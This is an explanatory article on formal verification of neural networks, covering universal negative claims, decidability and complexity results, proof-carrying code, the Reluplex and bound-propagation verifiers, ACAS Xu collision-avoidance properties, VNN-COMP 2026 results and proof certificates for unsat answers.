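# Formal proof that a learned system never does something

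## What it takes to prove that something never happens

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise description of what it must or must not do. For decades, researchers applied it to circuits and hand-written programs. They now also apply it to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These include neural networks and larger systems that contain one. A trained network is a list of numbers, often millions of them. Nobody wrote down the rules those numbers amount to, so an engineer cannot look for mistakes the way a programmer reads through code. But the network still carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so people can prove things about what it does.

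Many safety requirements are claims that something never happens, such as that a controller never steers into an obstacle or that a program never opens a protected file. Such a claim is much harder to prove than to disprove. The reason is logical and has little to do with neural networks, though a small network illustrates it well.

### One network and two claims

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, prints a network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns one. Between input and output sit three units of a very common kind, the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The whole network is one line of arithmetic:

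output = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

Given the inputs 3 and 2, the network returns 3.049, and given 4 and 9, it returns 9.026, so it seems to return roughly the larger of its two inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to use it for that and can tolerate an error of up to 0.1. One could claim either that some pair of inputs makes the network miss by more than 0.1 or that no pair does.

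On the inputs 4 and 93, the network returns 92.79, which is 0.21 too low. This one run proves the first claim and refutes the second, and anyone can check it by redoing the arithmetic. A *witness* is a single finite object that settles a claim once somebody has checked it, and a *counterexample* is a witness against a claim about all inputs.

Passing runs don't prove that a system never fails. An engineer who holds the first input at 4 and tries every whole number from 4 to 53 as the second will see fifty runs with no error above 0.1. The next run, at 54, exceeds that limit. More testing helped here only because there was a failure to find.

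With other weights, also from Bollig, three units of the same kind compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). This network always outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂. No list of runs can prove that, since every list leaves out some pairs of numbers, but a short argument can. The last two terms add up to x₂, whether x₂ is positive or negative. The first term is x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger, which makes the sum x₁, and zero otherwise, which makes the sum x₂. The argument covers infinitely many inputs because it groups them by which units are on and which are off, and within each group the network is linear.

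"No input makes the network miss" is a *universal negative claim*, meaning that no input, run or step ever produces a stated outcome. Establishing one requires a proof, or a complete enumeration if there are few enough cases to list. Random testing can bound how often failures occur, with some stated confidence, but this is a weaker result.

### What a specification can express

A proof needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Writing one was easy for the network above, but it is not easy for an image classifier. Bollig observes that defining mathematically which pictures show a dog would be extraordinarily hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network.

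So people specify other properties. A classifier is robust on a set of images R if, for every image x in R, it gives the same label to x and to every image x′ whose pixel values differ from those of x by at most ε in total. A lender can require that two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision. An engineer who wants to replace a large network with a small one can require that the two agree on every input in some range. Each of these properties covers all inputs of some kind, but is much weaker than requiring the classifier to be right, since even a network that labels every picture a cat is robust by this definition.

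### Sigma-1 and Pi-1

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, start from a check that a program can always finish. Given a problem *a* and a candidate answer *w*, it returns yes or no. Logicians call a claim of the form "some *w* passes the check" Σ₁ (Sigma-1), and a claim of the form "every *w* passes", or equally "every *w* fails", Π₁ (Pi-1). The letters come from an old notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product. The 1 means that the claim contains a single unbounded "some" or "every", counting several of the same kind in a row as one.

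For a program P, the check is whether P violates its specification within *s* steps on input *x*. The step limit guarantees that the check ends. "P is unsafe" means that some *x* and *s* yield a violation, which is a Σ₁ claim. "P is safe" means that no *x* and *s* do, which is a Π₁ claim. An attacker can therefore prove P unsafe with a single input that causes a violation, but a defender cannot prove P safe by testing inputs one at a time and finding no violation.

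This fits only those requirements whose violation shows up in a finite stretch of a run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definition. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A property is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it has a point by which the damage is done: take the states up to that point, continue them in any way at all, and the result still breaks the property. In symbols, where σ is a run, σᵢ its first *i* states and β any continuation:

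if σ violates P, then there is an *i* such that σᵢβ violates P for every β

"Two processes never use the printer at once" is a safety property, since a violation happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come however long a customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements *liveness properties*, and they prove that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. A program that does nothing satisfies "never open the safe", so a proof of safety alone is no evidence that a system is useful.

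### What a program can settle

A question is *decidable* if some program always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. A property is *confirmable* if some program eventually outputs yes for every case that has it and never for a case that lacks it, though the program may run forever on cases that lack it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares a confirmable property to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. Σ₁ properties are exactly the confirmable ones. To confirm one, a program tries the candidates in order and stops at the first that passes.

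If a property and its opposite are both confirmable, the question is decidable, because you can alternate between the two searches and one of them must stop. So if a Σ₁ question is undecidable, the matching "never" is not confirmable. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

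A single pass through a ReLU network is far from that extreme. Bollig translates the network into formulas of linear arithmetic to show that the question is decidable. In these formulas, either a unit's weighted sum is zero or less and it outputs zero, or the sum is positive and it outputs the sum. A known procedure can decide every formula of this kind, but it can take too long. Each unit may be on or off, so a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰.

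For finite problems such as this one, the counterparts of Σ₁ and Π₁ are the classes *NP* and *coNP*. A question is in NP if every "yes" case has a short witness that a program can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean within some fixed power of the size of the problem. A question is in coNP if every "no" case has such a witness. "Does some input in this region produce a bad output?" is in NP, and "does every input in this region produce an allowed output?" is in coNP.

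We can prove membership in NP by guessing, for each unit, whether it is on or off. This leaves a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. The simpler argument, which is to guess an input, run the network and look at the output, is incomplete. As *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out, the guessed input must also be short, and the simpler argument doesn't rule out one with far too many digits.

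The question is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the "every input" version is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in coNP, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. These worst-case results leave room for methods that do well on the networks people actually build, but they rule out any method that is fast on all networks unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

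When a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as when a controller acts, changes the situation and acts again, the difficulty of the question can depend on how long the network may run. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks with at most four units per layer and ask whether some starting point in a region ever leads to a bad region. If the question includes a step limit and its size grows in proportion to that limit, it is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, so that a few digits can specify a very long run, the question moves up to NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponentially more time. With no limit, the question is Σ₁, meaning that a yes answer can be confirmed, but it is undecidable because such a network can imitate any computer program.

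One objection is that the construction stores an unlimited amount of data in the digits of a single exact number, which no physical machine can do. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach, and the check would count as a proof. Kang and Kim grant this but reply that *n* runs to billions. The objection is mathematically correct but doesn't help an engineer who can check only a tiny fraction of the states. Whether the rest are finite or infinite in number, the engineer needs an argument that doesn't go through them one at a time.

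### A proof is a witness too

Undecidability means that no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. It doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular program is safe, just as mathematicians can prove theorems without a general method for finding proofs.

The on-and-off argument for the network that returns the larger number shows how a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. To cover runs of unlimited length, a proof also needs an *invariant*, a condition that is true in every starting state, stays true after any step that begins with it true, and rules out the bad outcome. It therefore holds after any number of steps, and one can establish this by checking only starting states and single steps, without following a run.

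Once such a proof exists, it is a finite text that a program can check line by line. This puts the defender in a better position than the bare logic suggested, because although "P is safe" is Π₁ and has no witness among P's runs, "there is a proof that P is safe" is Σ₁, and the proof is its witness. Kang and Kim emphasize this with good reason, since it means the defender can *search* for a proof of safety in the way an attacker searches for a flaw. The search may still fail, because if the logic is consistent, unsafe programs have no such proof and some safe programs have none in a given logical system either. The searcher therefore cannot conclude from a long run of failures whether the program is safe.

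Kang and Kim prove that an AI system could not get around this, however capable it was and even if it were trained on every proof ever written. They consider any computable method that proposes candidates, together with any computable rule for when to give up. If the underlying question is undecidable, the combination wrongly answers "no" on infinitely many problems that do have an answer. A better proposer finds more proofs in the time available, which may be very useful, but a failed search is still not evidence that no proof exists.

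### Trusting the checker instead of the author

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a system. For neural networks, it usually looks for an input that violates the specification and reports *sat* if one exists and *unsat* if none does. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false claim proved. It is *complete* if it settles every claim of the kind it is built for, given enough time. A verifier can have either property without the other. For example, a program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound but never settles a claim.

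Users are most exposed when a verifier is unsound. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) notes that several verifiers have contained errors, and that these matter more for an *unsat* answer than for a *sat* one. A user can check a *sat* answer by running the network on the input that comes with it, but an *unsat* answer typically comes with nothing to check. It needs a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program, the *proof checker*, can go through step by step. Such certificates may be very long. The paper points out that a way to produce short ones for every *unsat* case would amount to a proof that NP equals coNP, which it describes as a major open problem.

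The idea of shipping something together with a proof about it is older than neural network verification. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced it as *proof-carrying code*. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can run outside code much faster if it lets that code into its own memory, but the code can then wreck the kernel. The kernel's designers therefore publish a safety policy that sets out which memory a program may read and write, and what it may assume when it starts. Whoever writes the code must supply a proof that it obeys the policy.

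The kernel works backwards through the instructions it has received to compute a logical formula, the safety predicate, which is true only if every memory access is permitted. It then checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula, so it does not have to rely on the author's claim about what was proved. In one example, a seven-instruction program may update an entry in a table only if a tag beside the entry is not zero. The formula covers every address and every state of memory that satisfies the starting assumptions, and checking its proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

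An attacker can't use tampering to get code that violates the policy accepted. Changing the code will very likely change the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. Changing the proof will usually make it invalid. If someone changes both and the check still succeeds, the new code also obeys the policy, and the kernel can accept it regardless of who wrote it.

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on four packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Each filter was checked once, which took about 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and then ran with no further safety checks. The usual method at the time, which interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as it ran, was about ten times slower. For one filter, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, roughly a second of traffic on the network they measured. The core of the checker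 was about five pages of C code.

Whoever writes the code may use any method to find the proof, however complicated or unreliable, because the user does not depend on that method. Necula's follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, lists what the user does depend on, which is the implementation of the checker and the soundness of the safety policy. Necula and Lee's proofs concern a simplified model of the processor that leaves out its cache, timing and interrupts, so they apply to the real machine only as far as the model matches it in the respects that matter. The policy also has to forbid the right things, which the checker cannot verify.

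Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, argues for extending the approach to programs that contain neural networks. A mature network verifier is large and complicated, and proving it correct would be close to infeasible, so it makes more sense to have the verifier emit a certificate and to put the effort into a small program that checks it. This checker has to be much simpler than the verifier and have strong guarantees of its own, because otherwise the user still has to trust unproven software.

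Proofs are harder to find for neural networks than they were for the four packet filters. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions and no loops, and Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds on each when it did not get stuck and need the programmer's help. A neural network has no loops either, but every ReLU unit in it is a branch, and each one can double the number of cases.

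## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proving a property for every input in a range

Much of the research on verifying neural networks grew out of one family of networks, built for an early prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. These networks take only five numbers as input, each with a plain physical meaning, so an engineer can write exact requirements for them, which nobody can do for pictures of dogs. In 2017, some of these requirements took days of computing to prove. The best verifiers can now prove or disprove every one of them within a limit of about two minutes each.

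### A lookup table replaced by 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of possible midair collisions. ACAS X is a newer system of this kind, and ACAS Xu, its version for unmanned aircraft, advises whether and how to turn. The developers stored this advice in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried people who had to fit it into certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, which needed less than 3 megabytes in this form.

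Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Five are inputs to each network: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The other two are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of these two quantities.

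Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and returns five scores, one per advisory. One advisory is "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The lowest score determines the advisory.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It covers every input that meets these conditions:

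- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960

For all of these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Other properties require the reverse, for example that a network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. Property 7 requires that one network, used when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", never advises a strong turn. This property covers almost every input that the network can receive.

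### How Reluplex searched for violations

To prove property 3 for a network, a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. Everything in this search is a linear equation or inequality except the ReLU units. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, handles linear systems well. It starts with values that break some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time.

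Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex, which extends the simplex method to ReLU units. It stores each unit's values before and after the ReLU as two separate variables, and temporarily allows the second to differ from the ReLU of the first. They illustrate this by checking whether the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives an output of at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1.

Reluplex first sets every variable to zero. The output is now too small, so it raises the output to 0.5. The two units must add up to the output, so it sets the first unit's output to 0.5 as well. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. This forces x to be 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as the ReLU rule requires, and every constraint holds. Reluplex returns *sat*, with x = 0.5 as the witness, without having considered separately whether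 each unit was on or off.

If Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off. Within each case, it computes the range of values each variable can take. If a unit's input can only be positive, the unit must be on, and no split is needed. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, these ranges showed whether each remaining unit was on or off. Reluplex rules out a case when its constraints contradict each other. If it rules out every case, the answer is *unsat* and the property holds.

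General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. With a four-hour limit per problem, the best of them solved three of eight simple verification problems on two of the networks. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The ten properties gave 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex proved 130 of them, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. It proved property 3 for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues checked it, in about eight hours total. Property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, was much harder. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours, using 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. The fifth timeout was on property 7. Checking property 6 on a single network took 50 hours.

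Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues later judged this behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. The remaining refutation, which took Reluplex 11 hours to find, exposed a real fault in one network, which disagreed with the lookup table on that input. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

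Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that its answers were sound, so strictly speaking its 130 proofs depended on those errors staying small.

### Three ways to bound a two-unit network

Most of today's leading verifiers start from a different question. They ask how large or small an output could possibly be, and they accept an overestimate if it is good enough to settle the claim. A network with two inputs and two units shows how this works:

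output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The network in this example takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes the distance between them. It is the Reluplex example with x₁ − x₂ in place of x. Its maximum output is 1, so the claim that the output never exceeds 1.5 is correct. A verifier has to prove the claim without relying on the fact that the network computes a distance.

Tracking intervals needs the least computation. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is above 1.5, so the method fails to prove the property, but it doesn't find a counterexample either. An output of 2 would require x₁ to exceed x₂ by 1 and x₂ to exceed x₁ by 1 at the same time, which is impossible. The method can't rule this out because intervals don't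 capture how the two units depend on the same inputs.

A *linear relaxation* does keep such a record. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the lowest straight line that stays above the graph runs between the graph's two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

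output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which leaves a bound of 1 for every pair of inputs and proves the claim.

Splitting into cases works too. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and the second outputs 0. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the output is always at most 1. One split was enough for two units because each case determines which formula both units follow.

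### Bound propagation with branch and bound

*Bound propagation* applies the linear relaxation to a network with many layers. For property 3, a verifier might analyze the "clear of conflict" score minus the strong-left score. If this difference is positive throughout the region, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score there.

The difference is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. To find a lower bound, the verifier replaces each unit that has a positive weight with a line below its graph, and each unit that has a negative weight with a line above it. This gives a weighted sum of the values one layer further back. The verifier repeats this step until the sum contains only the five inputs. That sum is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the top, so the final bound takes a single evaluation.

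Above the graph, the line between the end points is the natural choice, but below the graph any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Different slopes give different final bounds, all of them correct, so the verifier can adjust the slopes step by step, much as one trains a network, until the bound is tight enough or stops improving.

If the bound still doesn't settle whether the property holds, the verifier uses *branch and bound*. It picks a unit that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases and computes new bounds for each. It discards the cases where the bounds rule out a violation and splits the rest again. If no cases remain, the property holds. If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, it reports that input. The search must end because once every unit is fixed as on or off, only a linear problem remains. When a network has few inputs, as in ACAS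 Xu, cutting the input ranges into smaller boxes can be faster than splitting on units.

A split only helps if the bounds make use of it. In the two-unit network, suppose the verifier has assumed that x₁ − x₂ is not negative. If it computes the range of x₂ − x₁ from the inputs alone, it still gets −1 to 1 and doesn't notice that the second unit is off. The remedy is to add a multiple of the assumption to the bound. For any β that is not negative,

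x₂ − x₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁) + β(x₁ − x₂)

because the added term cannot be negative in this case. With β = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the second unit is off. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built such multipliers into bound propagation and let the computer optimize them. Earlier verifiers had handled splits by solving a linear program for each case. The new method was up to a thousand times faster, partly because a graphics processor can run it on many cases at once. It became part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition that year and also in 2025 and 2026.

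### Why some networks remain hard

The worst case is still hard, because ReLU verification is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues showed this by turning 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into questions about networks. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit can then evaluate the clause "a or b or not c":

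y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the unit outputs 0, and y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. A network can compute one such y for each of n clauses and add them up. The total is n exactly when every clause is true.

The difficulty is that a network's inputs are real numbers, which can also lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause passes, whatever the formula. The construction therefore needs an extra part that rejects such inputs. The one that Katz and colleagues print doesn't do this, since every value between 0 and 1 passes it, including ½. But it is easy to repair. For each variable x, require that

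ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½

This is the two-unit network again, with its second input fixed at ½. It computes the distance from x to ½, and for x between 0 and 1, that distance is ½ only when x is 0 or 1. If we require the distance to be ½, the network has an input that meets all the requirements exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

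In the same construction, the relaxed bounds cannot exclude a violation until the verifier starts splitting. Replacing both units with their upper lines gives x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is ½ for every x, so x = ½ satisfies the relaxed condition. Each split forces one variable to be 0 or 1. The number of cases can double with each split, although contradictions usually appear long before the verifier has fixed every variable.

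If each additional undetermined unit doubled the work, proof time would grow exponentially, and a proof that takes an hour would take about 120 years with 20 more such units. Actual searches can be much faster. In the 2026 competition, one set of problems consisted of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, written as networks. Half of them had a solution. Four verifiers settled all 100 within the time limit, which was less than three hours for the whole set. Two others found a solution for each of the 50 solvable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable.

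### Results from the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

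α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and refuted it in 1,182. It left 208 unsettled and got one wrong. Almost a third of all the problems came from a single set about two small text classifiers, and it solved every one of those. Without them its success rate falls from 94% to 91%.

The table gives its results on seven of the 24 sets of problems in the main track.

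| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
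| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and left 77 of the transformer problems open. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, so most units stay on or stay off for every allowed input. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The people who set the problems also made the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets harder by removing images that a basic version of bound propagation could already verify.

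The harder problems show how much proofs depend on branching. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately omitted branching and instead searched for counterexamples, then tried bound propagation once, with optimized slopes. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982.

Even with branching, a verifier can run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers that he had trained to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the questions about one network. He then built a competition set of 60 questions that included some of these timeouts, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

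The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The competition does not yet require certificates for *unsat* answers, though the organizers hope to eventually. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties proved, far more than any other entry. The people who set these problems had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a tool that answered *unsat* every time might have scored just as well, and without certificates the competition had no way to detect it.

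Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 winner settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 of them *unsat*. The main track had 16 sets of problems that year and 24 in 2026, so the higher total in 2026 does not measure progress.

ACAS Xu allows a fairer comparison over a longer period, because the networks and the ten properties have not changed since 2017. The competition sets 186 problems, including properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and allows 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved all of them. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 in under three seconds for each network, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. It proved property 6 in about 10 seconds, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex. Better hardware explains some of the speedup, but a large part must come from better methods.

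Going by the order in which the report lists the problems, the results also show that property 7 is false. In 0.37 seconds, α,β-CROWN found an input with a large vertical separation for which the network advises a strong turn. Going by the same order, 34 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked violate property 2, while Reluplex had reported 35. At least one count must be wrong, unless the files changed in between.

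### What the properties leave out

A refutation shows that a network violates its specification, but someone still has to decide which of the two is wrong. In the 2026 results, properties 3 and 4 fail for three of the 45 networks, the ones used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. An intruder straight ahead is no immediate danger if it is well above or below, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice. Katz and colleagues had excluded these three networks from both properties, but the competition includes them and counts the six resulting refutations as correct.

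A proof covers only the stated region. By volume, the region in property 3 is about one part in 40 million of the inputs that property 7 allows. That region is dangerous and volume is a crude measure, but the other properties do not cover the rest. Six of the ten properties apply to only one network each.

The specifications for the text classifiers have a similar gap. One classifier is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, turned each into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier proves that every point in the box gets the right label. The proof doesn't apply if a user phrases the question in a way that falls outside the box.

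Even inside its region, property 3 requires very little. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees and moves it sideways by little more than 20 feet. A network could therefore satisfy the property and still give its warning far too late. The property also doesn't require the turn to be in a sensible direction. A network that alternated between weak left and weak right would pass, even though the aircraft would fly roughly straight.

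Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a single network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation that determines the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification research on these networks had ignored this, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions.

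Bak and Tran analyzed the full loop of network and aircraft, rounding positions and other quantities to a grid to keep the problem manageable. They worked backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. Finding no route from a safe starting point to a collision would have proved the rounded system safe. They did find such routes, but the rounding might have created them, so they made the grid finer and tried again. Eventually they found encounters in which the original system, without rounding, also steers the aircraft into a collision.

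## Proof certificates for neural network verifiers

Most verifiers give no evidence for an *unsat* answer, so the user has to trust the program that produced it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) notes that these programs can exceed 20,000 lines of code.

Isac and colleagues modified Marabou to supply the missing evidence. Marabou is a verifier that, like Reluplex, combines the simplex method with splits into on and off cases. Their version records a *proof tree* as it searches. Each branching point is a split on one ReLU unit, and each leaf is a case that the verifier ruled out, together with a short calculation that shows why.

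### A complete certificate for two units

The certificate for the network that computes the distance between two inputs is short enough to write out in full. The network outputs y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, the verifier has to show that no pair of inputs in this range gives y ≥ 1.5.

It splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, x₁ is at least x₂ and the second unit outputs 0. Four constraints then hold:

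- y ≥ 1.5
- y = x₁ − x₂
- x₁ ≤ 1
- x₂ ≥ 0

Together they give 1.5 ≤ y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 − 0 = 1, which is false, so this case is impossible. If the first unit is off, the same argument works with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A program can check this more easily if every constraint has its variables on the left and a "≤" in the middle:

- −y ≤ −1.5
- y − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0
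- x₁ ≤ 1
- −x₂ ≤ 0

Adding the four lines makes all the variables cancel and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5. The certificate for this leaf is therefore a list of four multipliers, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which specify how many times to count each line. In other proofs the multipliers may be any numbers that are not negative. If the constraints are Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, a certificate is a list of multipliers λ with

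λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

*Farkas' lemma*, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list of multipliers exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so every leaf that the verifier correctly rules out has a certificate. The certificate can also be short. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that with d variables, at most d + 1 of the multipliers need to be nonzero.

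The argument above is missing a step. The split fixed only the first unit as on, but the equation y = x₁ − x₂ also requires the second unit to be off. Linear arithmetic shows that the second unit's input, x₂ − x₁, is at most 0. Its output is then 0 by the definition of a ReLU, but that definition is not a linear constraint, so no list of multipliers can prove that the output is 0.

Isac and colleagues record such a step as a *bound-tightening lemma*. The lemma contains the known bound (the input is at most 0), the multipliers that prove it, the rule applied and the new bound (the output is at most 0). The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list, which also includes the rule that if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. Lemmas are worth the extra work because they avoid splits. Without this one, the verifier would also have to split on the second unit.

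### Recording and checking the proof

The simplex method produces the multipliers with little extra computation. It adds multiples of equations to one another until it finds a solution or reaches an equation that the bounds make impossible. This impossible equation is a combination of the original ones, so Marabou only has to record which multiples went into it.

Bounds are harder to track, because Marabou may tighten them many thousands of times and most of the intermediate bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues store only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound, and overwrite each list when its bound improves.

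The checker first reads the network and the property for itself and confirms that the root of the tree describes the same problem. Otherwise, a valid proof about another network could pass. The checker then goes through the tree, confirming that the branches at each split are the on and off cases of one of the network's units and that the rule at each lemma is on the list. At each leaf, it does the addition. It doesn't have to choose where to split, which is the hard part of the search.

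Isac and colleagues tested proof certificates on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, checking four properties for each. Marabou returned *unsat* on 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves because of rounding errors in the multipliers. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries.

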